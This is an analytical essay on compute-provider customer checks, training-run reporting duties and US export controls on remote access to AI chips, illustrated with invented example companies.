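The simplest remedy is to ask the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers obtain a declaration from anyone who wants enough hardware for a frontier run, check it automatically against how the machines are used, and investigate when the two do not match. The classifier would then only need to test whether the declaration is plausible. Since very few customers rent on this scale, the provider's engineers could review each doubtful case.

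This kind of monitoring may conflict with providers' promises to their customers. According to Heim and colleagues, providers do not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the machines working or comply with the law. Readings of power and traffic are less intrusive, and many providers already collect them, but the researchers think providers would need to explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use this information.

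Customers may object anyway, because such readings can reveal trade secrets. Jiang and colleagues' software works out how a customer has divided its model among the chips, a detail that customers on such platforms conceal. Some cloud companies develop their own models or have invested in AI developers, so a customer might reasonably worry about who inside the company sees the analysis.

Under the proposal, a mistaken report would give the US government a customer's payment details, the names of its owners and its log of internet addresses, even if the customer had only been running a finished model. Contracts usually permit disclosures that the law requires, but a provider that often reports customers by mistake will probably lose some of them to foreign competitors.

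### What the provider would "know" about three customers

The proposal required a provider to report a covered transaction only when it had "knowledge" of one, which includes being aware that one is highly probable. Providers therefore did not have to detect every training run, and how much detection a provider needs depends on what the customer tells it.

Aurvik, the fictional Swedish company, declares its training run in the contract, so the provider knows about the run from the day it signs and needs no classifier to detect it. The provider only has to check that the planned number of operations roughly fits the size of the rental.

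A Brazilian company might reserve 32,000 H100s for 90 days without saying why. Whether the provider must report this depends on the proposal's wording. The text held by AGORA covers a transaction if it "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Read literally, this includes the Brazilian rental, because the provider knows that a cluster of this size *could* train such a model. But the provider would then have to report every foreign rental of a large enough cluster, including those for inference, so the reports would not show which customers were training models.

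The proposal's example of computing credits points to a narrower reading, because the example depends on whether the investor has "reason to believe" that the company intends to train a covered model. If intention matters, the provider has to judge how likely the Brazilian company is to be planning a training run. The fixed period and the single fast network would both suggest training, since a company with a popular chatbot would normally want to keep its machines for longer and could spread them over several locations.

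A cautious provider would ask the company what the cluster is for. If the company refused to answer and the provider went ahead without reporting it, the department could argue that the provider had deliberately avoided learning the facts. If the company said it was running a finished model, the provider could probably rely on that answer until the way the machines were used contradicted it. The proposal does not expressly require providers to ask, and a final rule could have prevented many disputes by requiring it.

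A frontier training run is harder to recognise when the customer expands gradually. Suppose a Korean games company rented 4,000 H100s in January and added another 4,000 every month. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak performance, their combined total would pass 5 × 10^25 operations in mid-May and 10^26 in mid-July. The company would then be renting 28,000 chips, though no single request would have looked like the start of a frontier training run.

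The proposal covers arrangements that change so that they could now result in a covered model, and each monthly increase might count as such a change. But the company's total would include all its computing since January, from small experiments to running characters in its games, so passing 10^26 in July would not show that any one model had used that much. The provider might become suspicious over several weeks, with no clear day on which it "knew" and its 15 days to report began. It would do better to ask the company at a fixed point, such as half the threshold, where Egan and Heim place their first warning, and record the answer.

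The knowledge standard also gives providers a reason not to monitor their customers closely. A provider that installs software to analyse customers' power use may learn of training runs that it must then report, with heavy penalties if it fails to. It can reduce that risk by not installing the software. The department could call this deliberate avoidance, but it is far from clear that declining to build a detection system amounts to avoiding facts. The yearly certification would have weakened the incentive somewhat, because providers would have had to describe the tools they used to detect training.

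### Runs divided among sites or providers

A developer can spread a training run over more than one place without meaning to hide it. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* describes jobs so large that they have to run across several clusters and even several data center buildings.

If one provider owns all the sites, its billing records cover the whole run, and it can see the traffic between sites. The problem is then legal. The order's provisional conditions refer to machines in "a single datacenter", so a run across two distant sites might not count, whatever its size. The department could have removed this limit in its interpretive rules.

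Dividing a run among providers is a more serious problem. If two providers each supply 16,000 H100s for 90 days, each sees at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is half the threshold, so neither would have anything to report even if both were honest.

When a training run is divided among providers, each might still notice signs of it. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers monitor how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, because a customer with an unusually powerful cluster deserves attention even if it stays below the threshold. They also expect a normal frontier run to exchange little data with the outside world, so a provider would have reason to ask about a cluster that appears to be training while constantly exchanging data with another company's machines. However, Rahman and Tajdari note that the case for detecting divided runs depends on each provider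 being able to recognise training on its own chips.

Someone would then have to combine the two providers' information, and the proposal did not assign that task to anyone. The department would receive no training report from either provider, and it could request more information under § 7.308 only after an initial report. The yearly certifications would give the number of customers but would not name ordinary ones. A foreign reseller that bought from both providers might know about the whole run, but it, too, would have to report only if it recognised what the customer was doing.

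Providers could not freely compare their customer lists either. The proposal restricts the sharing of identity records with third parties, with an exception for "threat information" shared between providers. That exception suits evidence about hackers, but it probably does not cover the name of a law-abiding company that rents many chips. The proposal's wording against arrangements designed to get around the rules refers to the bans on particular persons and countries in § 7.307 and does not mention training reports.

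The department might still discover a divided run if it already suspected the customer. Investigators could use ordinary legal process to obtain each provider's records and add up the chip-hours. To find such a run without prior suspicion, the government would need every provider to report its large foreign customers at a threshold well below 10^26 operations, and officials would then have to match the names across providers.

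## Whose training the duty would reveal

Under the January 2024 proposal, even a provider that recognised every large training run on its machines would have reported only those of foreign customers. Most leading AI developers are American, and several train their models in their own data centers. The government would therefore have learned about only a small part of the training that worried it.

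### Why the duty stopped at foreign customers

The limit comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers only threats from abroad and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. If a Texas developer with only American owners rents machines from a cloud company in Virginia, there is normally no foreign interest to regulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore left such accounts out of the rule, including the duty to file training reports.

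The limit does little harm to deterrence, because the hackers who prompted the 2021 order were foreign. It is a much bigger problem for visibility. Suppose Barlow Labs, an invented Texas company, rents the same number of chips as Aurvik from the same provider and trains a model of the same size. The two models could be equally dangerous and easy to steal, but the department would receive a report only about Aurvik's.

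A foreign developer might also avoid a report by renting through an American subsidiary. The draft requires a report on any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", which should cover a Delaware company that trains a model for its Swedish parent. But only individuals count as beneficial owners. If the parent is a listed company in which nobody holds 25 percent, and Americans run the subsidiary, the provider might conclude that the customer has no foreign beneficial owner, which would put the whole account outside the rule. The department could reply that the parent's executives in Stockholm have "substantial control" over the subsidiary, but the draft does not define that term.

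### Who rents and who owns

Whether the department would hear about a training run depends on who the developer is and whose machines it uses.

| Developer and machines | Examples | Training report under the January 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer, American provider | Mistral and Cohere, renting from CoreWeave | Yes, if the model meets the technical conditions |
| Foreign developer, foreign subsidiary of an American provider | Many European customers of the largest clouds | Only if the subsidiary counts as a foreign reseller |
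| American developer, American provider | OpenAI, Anthropic | No |
| American developer, its own data center | Google, Meta, xAI | No |
| Foreign developer, its own data center | DeepSeek | No |
| Foreign developer, foreign provider | Moonshot AI, with credits for Alibaba's cloud | Only if the provider resells American capacity |

The American developers that rent computing power do so on a very large scale. OpenAI long relied on Microsoft's cloud, and by the end of 2025 it also had contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Anthropic trains on machines from Amazon and Google. These are the customers whose training a cloud provider could see most easily, but both are American companies.

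Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, in its own data centers. xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models. Meta has mostly trained on its own clusters, although it signed large rental contracts in 2025. When a developer uses its own machines, there is no customer to check. Developers can also switch between renting machines and using their own. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would spend $50 billion on data centers built for its own use.

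The proposal was best suited to reveal foreign developers that rent from American companies. In April 2025, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, named the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere among the first customers for its newest machines. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. Officials would obviously have been interested in a report about a customer like ByteDance.

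The training run would still have had to reach the provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. Mistral announced in December 2025 that it had trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips would need more than two and a half years to reach the threshold. Mistral would therefore have been far below it even if it had rented every chip from an American provider. Other foreign developers may have used much more computation since then, but a reporting duty with that threshold could easily have produced no reports in its first year.

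The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries could have removed many of the remaining cases. Amazon's cloud business normally signs contracts with European customers through a company in Luxembourg, while Microsoft and Google use companies in Ireland. So a European developer can use an American cloud without having a contract with an American company. Whether anyone had to report the developer's training might have depended on the cloud provider's internal contracts, which determine whether the subsidiary resells its parent's capacity or rents out its own machines. The department would have done well to settle this in the final rule.

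The developers in the last two rows of the table have no American provider. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own AI chips. It reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. At the same assumed efficiency, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the provisional threshold. V3 drew worldwide attention for performing so well at its cost. The proposal would not have covered its training, both because DeepSeek did not rent from an American company and because the run was too small.

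Supporters of the proposal could reply that the government can question American developers directly, while foreign ones are harder to reach. That is a fair reason to start with foreign customers, but only if the government does collect the information from American developers, as the Commerce Department planned to do in 2024.

### The domestic proposal of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful AI models. That September, the bureau proposed in the Federal Register to make such reporting permanent (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

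The September proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", which the department defined in almost the same words as "U.S. person" in the cloud proposal. Under the two rules together, American developers would have reported their own training wherever it took place, and American cloud providers would have reported their foreign customers' training.

The department could not present American developers as a foreign threat, so it based the domestic rule on a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. In the rule's preamble, the department argues that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software will need to build powerful AI models into their products. To plan for this, it says, the government has to know who is developing such models, whether the models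 are reliable and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. Some Republican critics thought Biden was stretching a law about defense production to regulate AI.

An American company would have had to notify the department in either of two cases:

- It was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months.
- It was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second and networking of over 300 gigabits per second, or planned to do so within six months.

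This was a clear improvement on the provisional conditions in Biden's order, because the number of operations alone could make a training run reportable, however slow the cluster was. The department also said that the speed of a cluster must not include the gain from skipping zeros, and that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It still did not say which number format to use, and that choice could halve or double the number of chips needed to make a cluster reportable.

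Companies would have filed their notices every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Suppose Barlow Labs, like Aurvik, starts a large run on 10 March. If Barlow had planned the run by 15 January, the department would have learned of it 54 days before it began, earlier than any cloud report could have informed it. If Barlow decided on the run in February, its next notice would not have been due until 15 April, 36 days into the run, whereas Aurvik's provider would have had to report by 16 March.

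After the quarterly notice, the department would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If the department sent its questions to Barlow on 15 April, the answers would be due on 15 May. A 90-day training run would still be under way then, but a 57-day run would have ended on 6 May.

The answers would have been much more informative than a cloud provider's report. They had to cover the company's safety measures, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The preamble mentions tests of whether a model can make biological weapons easier to acquire, find flaws in software or copy itself.

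The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also observed that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models, so the rule was mainly about the next generation of models.

Some commenters wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a chip registry to track large collections of hardware. Both would have given the government a source of information other than the developers, whom it would otherwise have had to trust to report their own plans honestly.

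Comments closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA still listed the rule as not final in November, and there is no sign that the department finished it before Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation may have weakened the legal basis of this rule less than that of the cloud training reports. The department's power to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order, so a later administration could perhaps revive the rule's reports without a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

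### California's attempt to cover every customer

California's legislature tried to apply customer checks to Americans as well. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August, was mostly about the safety duties of AI developers, but it also had a section for anyone operating a large computing cluster. An analysis for the California Assembly described that section as "know your customer" requirements.

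The checks applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever the customer's nationality. The operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, e-mail address and telephone number, and keep a log of internet addresses. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, which would have settled the case of the Brazilian company that reserves 32,000 chips without saying why. If the customer came back for another rental on that scale, the operator had to repeat the checks.

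A state can use its general powers to regulate business without a foreign emergency, so the bill could treat Barlow and Aurvik alike. But its checks were lighter than the federal ones. They did not cover beneficial owners, and a company could give corporate contact details instead of naming an individual. The maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was $50,000, far less than under the federal proposal.

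Until 2027, the bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run that costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour would cost $98 million at $1.40, so a fall in cloud prices could have released a developer from the law without making its model any safer. The legislature dealt better with developers who build on somebody else's model, by also counting further training of a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

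The bill's great weakness as a way to reveal frontier training was that operators did not have to report anything unless asked. They would have kept records for seven years and given them to the state's Attorney General on request, but the Attorney General would have needed some reason to ask. The bill also used the definition of a cluster from Biden's order, so it would not have covered an operator with 32,000 H100s. Unlike the federal proposal, it would have required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines promptly.

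Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and took too little account of how people would use them, so the public might feel safer than it was. His objection had little to do with the customer checks, but the veto blocked them along with the rest of the bill. California passed a new law on frontier AI a year later without the checks.

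### Reports from the developers themselves

Lawmakers have since placed the duty to report mainly on developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the furthest-reaching example. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the European threshold or learning that it will. If Aurvik knows on 1 March that its model will need 10^26 operations, its notice is due by 15 March, one day before the American provider's report would have been due.

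The EU duty applies to any developer that puts its model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whoever owns the machines. It covers OpenAI on rented machines, Google on its own and DeepSeek in China, if they offer large enough models in Europe. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The act does not cover models made only for military use, and a company that never offers its model in Europe may have nothing to notify.

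California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a cloud contract for a single run does not cover. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not require developers to announce the start of a training run.

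New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also put duties on frontier developers. None of these laws requires the developer to report to the Commerce Department, so the department would have to rely on state offices or the European Commission to share what they learn.

An authority can learn from these laws what a developer has found out about its model, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests or an incident during internal use, even if the developer owns its data center. A cloud provider has almost none of this information. But under these laws the authority depends on the developer to come forward and tell the truth. A cloud provider has metered the machines and been paid for them, so its report could expose a developer that ignored the law, understated its computation or had no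 plans to sell in Europe. The report could also reach the authority in the first weeks of training, whereas most of the information from the American state laws arrives around a model's release or after something has gone wrong. Neither source would reveal a foreign military laboratory that trains on its own machines and keeps the model to itself.

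## Customer checks as a way to deny computing power to rival states

A government would learn from training reports who is building large models. American export controls on AI chips are meant instead to deny computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended these controls to rented computing power, so chip suppliers and data centers now have to check their customers to comply.

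The *denial purpose* of customer checks is to keep computing power from named states and their companies, whatever they intend to do with it. Suppose Tanshan Imaging, an invented company from Shenzhen, wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train software that finds tumours in X-rays. It does not plan to hack anyone, so there is no misuse to deter, and its model is much too small to count as a frontier model. A government that wants to deny computing power to China would still want the provider to find out where Tanshan has its headquarters. On denial grounds, that government would have no interest in Aurvik, the invented Swedish developer, even if Aurvik rented thirty times as many chips to train a far more powerful model.

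The argument for ignoring a customer's intentions is that computing power has many uses. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things a rented cluster could support. A provider can't see what Tanshan is running, and Tanshan may not know what the Chinese government will ask of it next year. The drawback is that the rule also restricts customers who only want to find tumours.

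### Renting what a company could not buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the restrictions to chips shipped anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in China or another listed country. Neither rule expressly covered a Chinese company that rented access to chips in somebody else's data center.

In January 2009, long before anyone rented chips to train language models, the department advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). On this view, no chip is exported to a Chinese company when it sends data to a machine in Malaysia and gets back a trained model.

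Chinese customers made use of this. In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations that had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. One of them, Shenzhen University, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. It bought the access through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon may have known more about the intermediary than about the university. Amazon said it complied with American law, and it probably did under the department's reading of that law.

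The university's purchase was small. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, enough to run eight chips for about ten weeks. The case shows that the gap existed but gives little indication of how much computing power Chinese companies were getting through it. Trade patterns suggest that the total was much larger. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of importers of advanced American chips as Chinese demand moved to neighbouring countries. Some of those chips served Chinese renters, and smugglers probably took others into China, but import figures don't distinguish between the two.

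In a 2023 paper on access to controlled chips through the cloud, Heim and Egan thought rentals allowed more precise controls than sales, because a provider can meter and cut off a rented chip but not a sold one. They favoured restricting the large-scale uses that matter most for national security over banning all Chinese customers. A ban could push those customers to foreign clouds and give up the leverage that renting provides.

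### Attempts to close the gap

The department first tried to close the gap by basing license requirements on what a renter would do with the chips. On 13 May 2025, it issued guidance that a supplier might need a license to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train AI models for companies from China or other listed countries. This applied only if the model was meant to support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers seldom know whether a cloud provider's customers have such a purpose, so ordinary commercial renting could continue.

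The department also published a list of warning signs that chips might be headed to a forbidden user. According to the National Law Review, it drew suppliers' attention to data centers of more than 10 megawatts. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts could power about 7,000 of them.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of a restricted item over a network much as it controls exports. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The newer bill had not become law when the department issued its November rule, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

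Three days after the House vote, the department made it easier to sell some chips outright to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began reviewing license applications for chips below a performance ceiling, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the manufacturer shipped to American customers.

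One condition, according to the Federal Register, is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. A Chinese data center that bought H200s would have to screen its users on behalf of the US government and exclude customers such as those on American restricted lists. This is much narrower than a ban on all Chinese companies. It also depends on a business inside China to do the checking, and American officials would find it hard to verify the results there.

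In further guidance on 31 May 2026, the department confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips applies to companies from the listed countries wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. Tanshan could not avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean company.

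### What triggers a license

The department announced its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, while the public can still comment for 60 days. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the department had never enforced.

The central provision, § 744.24, requires a license to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, when the person doing so knows they are going to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from listed countries. It does not directly forbid renting out computers. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Those 22 include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central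 African Republic, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department evidently reused a list that it keeps for other purposes, since Haiti is not generally considered a rival in AI.

Like other export controls on chips, the rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, which is its peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 for 16-bit numbers. The license requirement applies when the data center gives companies from listed countries access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Tanshan's 1,000 chips have a total of 15.8 million TPP, so a supplier that knows about Tanshan needs a license to sell the data center more chips.

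The department reviews applications case by case, so a license requirement does not always mean denial. The rule also lets the department tell particular companies that they need a license for certain shipments.

Customers can't stay below the limit simply by spreading their work over several buildings. The rule adds up the computing power a customer gets from "linked data centers", which are connected physically or digitally and share resources and workloads as a single system. If Tanshan rents 500 chips in Johor and 500 in Singapore from an operator that manages both sites together, the total is 1,000.

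But Tanshan could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and have 3,500 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them. If it used them all for one training run, the department could argue that the shared workload had linked the sites. However, each operator would see only a customer below the limit and might have no reason to ask whether it was renting chips elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether a data center has to add its small customers together. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" from a listed country, whereas the National Law Review says the threshold applies to access for "companies". A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms would exceed the limit if the firms are counted together, but would be far below it if they are counted separately. The department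 could settle this in the final version.

The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a Singaporean AI company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for Tanshan under contract. The data center's customer is Singaporean, but the computing power is for a Chinese company. WilmerHale points out that the rule can also apply when such a customer provides models to a company from a listed country. This could extend the rule to services that the 2024 proposal, which covered only infrastructure, left out.

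The rule does not exempt American operators' data centers abroad, but it does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Section 744.24 therefore does not apply to rentals such as ByteDance's reported one from Oracle. The identity checks and training reports in the 2024 proposal would have covered such a rental if the model was large enough to report, but they remain a proposal.

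### Asking about a customer's customers

A chip supplier normally knows which data center it is selling to, but not who rents the machines afterwards. Under the rule, a supplier that wants to show it did not know about a forbidden use must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to give it to the department.

Those checks must cover whether persons from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. This is broader than the license test, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The department said it wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in the National Law Review). If Tanshan's founders set up a nominally independent company in Singapore, the check should at least reveal their involvement, although it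 would be no better than any other ownership check at exposing a well-built front company.

If the data center refuses to answer or lacks the information, the rule treats this as a red flag. The department then presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider could sometimes reduce its legal risk by learning less about its customers, but the new presumption largely removes that advantage. A data center that can't describe its customers may be unable to buy advanced chips, which is a stronger incentive to check than the distant prospect of a fine.

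The duty continues after the sale. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must tell the buyer that it will need authorization to supply computing power above the limit to companies from listed countries later. Suppose the data center in Johor bought 5,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and agrees a year later to rent 1,000 of them to Tanshan. Although the chips don't move, the department regards the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator must apply for a license even if another company imported the chips.

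This arrangement gives the department some influence over foreign data centers that it could not easily regulate as cloud providers. That influence depends on the operators wanting more American chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to cooperate, although it would risk losing access to spare parts and future generations of chips.

The department also began to require a license for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there too high to rely on these checks. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends the department monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

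### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Many data centers already had Chinese customers when the rule took effect. Those that supply these customers with significant computing power and want to continue must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying is apparently not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because the department was slow to answer.

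The provision is vague for a rule with such serious consequences. WilmerHale notes that it does not identify which prohibition these licenses would exempt an operator from. It also does not define "significant" for this purpose, although the department seems to mean the limit of 12 million TPP.

The rule makes one exception based on what the customer does with the chips. A data center can supply any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content on a shopping site or social network, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it must not generate new content. The department reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese video app could therefore rent 10,000 chips without a license to choose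 which clips people see next, while Tanshan needs a license to look for tumours with 1,000.

A provider can check where a customer has its headquarters without knowing what the customer is running, but to rely on the exception, somebody has to be reasonably sure that a cluster of thousands of chips is never used to train a language model. None of the detection experiments on chips' power use and network traffic set out to prove that a customer uses a cluster for only one kind of AI, so suppliers will probably have to depend heavily on contracts and the customer's word.

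### The dispute over legal authority

The department calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". WilmerHale is less sure that the department has the power to impose all of it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control items such as chips, software and technology. The new rule appears to go further and regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The department had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority, so critics can reasonably question whether the 2018 act is sufficient.

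The department has a good answer for new shipments, because export controls have long depended on who will use an item and for what, and the license requirement applies to a physical chip on its way to a data center. Its case is weaker for chips that are already abroad. Years before this rule, the regulations already treated a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. But a renter never takes possession of the chip, and the department had told companies since 2009 that selling computation does not send the user an item. A court could plausibly side with either view.

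The department also claims that some rentals were illegal before November 2026. Since 2023, the older § 744.23 has required a license for advanced chips shipped "for" a company from a listed country. The department now reads this to cover shipments to a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. It says companies that broke this rule should report themselves.

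The older test and the new one can give different results. If a data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to Tanshan, the rented chips are below the new test's threshold of 12 million TPP. But Tanshan uses 60 percent of the data center's capacity, so on the department's reading the supplier needed a license even in 2024. If a data center with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to Tanshan, it passes the older test, because Tanshan uses only 10 percent of the capacity, but fails the new one.

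Morrison Foerster calls the department's statements about past rentals "contestable", and the National Law Review ridicules them as a retroactive ban. Companies could rely on the 2009 advice, and the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. The May 2025 guidance also suggested that a license was needed only for particular military and intelligence uses. A supplier penalized for a 2024 sale could argue that it lacked fair notice. The department can answer that a data center built mainly to serve a Chinese company is naturally described as being "for" that company. That seems fair when a single customer takes nearly all the capacity, but much less so when it takes 51 percent.

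The rule's unusual origin adds to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The bureau still has to interpret and enforce the rule and decide on license applications, and companies may wonder how firmly it will do so.

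### A limit far below frontier training

The limit of 12 million TPP concerns the speed of the machines, so it does not directly show how large a model a customer could train. For a 90-day run on 758 H100s, with the same assumptions as before about peak speed and efficiency, the calculation is

758 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is roughly one fortieth of 10^26 FLOP, the provisional threshold for training reports. A customer at the limit would have to train for more than ten years to reach that threshold.

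As hardware improves, it takes fewer chips to exceed the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it, or 223 of the newer B300. Four racks of B300s are enough, so a facility that needs a license can fit in a fairly small room.

A low limit makes sense if the aim is denial. In around five months, 758 H100s could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, so a company renting just below the limit could still train a model on that scale. With the 3,500 chips that Tanshan might collect from five separate operators, the same training would take about a month. A higher limit would allow much more training, but a lower one would require more companies like Tanshan to get a license for work unrelated to powerful AI.

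Denial can also fail because customers have alternatives. A Chinese developer can use chips it bought before the controls, chips designed in China, smuggled chips or H200s sold under license. The rule probably makes computing power more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies, and it may slow those that depend on renting abroad. How much it slows them depends on the supply of these alternatives, which customer checks can't affect.

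### What the rule reveals about training

The department will learn something about training from the rule, even though the rule does not require anyone to report a training run. Data centers that want to keep large customers from listed countries must identify themselves and apply for licenses by February 2027. Their applications should show which companies from those countries rent on a large scale, where, and from whom. The reports on recommender systems will also identify some customers that do not need a license. In the five countries with their own license requirement, monthly reports on shipments to American-owned recipients will help officials track where advanced chips have gone.

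Suppliers will also hold information about data centers' customer checks, which the department did not have before and can request. If officials later suspect that a particular company has trained a dangerous model, they could use the information to find out at least which data centers had reason to know the company.

None of these documents has to include the information a training report would contain. An official who reads an application for Tanshan's 1,000 chips may learn that Tanshan wants 15.8 million TPP for a year, but not necessarily how many models it will train, when a run will begin, or how it will protect the weights. The department can ask for more before it grants a license, and an applicant has good reason to answer. If the department refuses the license, it loses this source of information, because a customer that moves to Chinese chips has no American supplier asking questions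 about it.

Most frontier training is outside the rule. Aurvik can rent 32,000 H100s in Ireland without triggering a report, because nobody from a listed country owns it, and Barlow Labs can do the same in Texas. The department would also receive no report if DeepSeek trained on its own chips in China.

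## How each purpose would shape the duty, and what it would cost

The 2024 proposal combined identity checks and training reports in one regulation, with the same definition of a foreign customer and the same penalties. The Commerce Department could have written a simpler rule for either purpose alone. The table compares a duty that serves only deterrence with one that serves only visibility.

| | Deterrence alone | Visibility alone |
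|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreigners, whom American police can rarely arrest | Every developer, wherever it is based |
| Account that triggers the duty | Any account, including a free trial | Only an account large enough for frontier training |
| Facts collected | Real identity, payment details, log-ins | Developer and owners, planned computation, dates, security of the weights |
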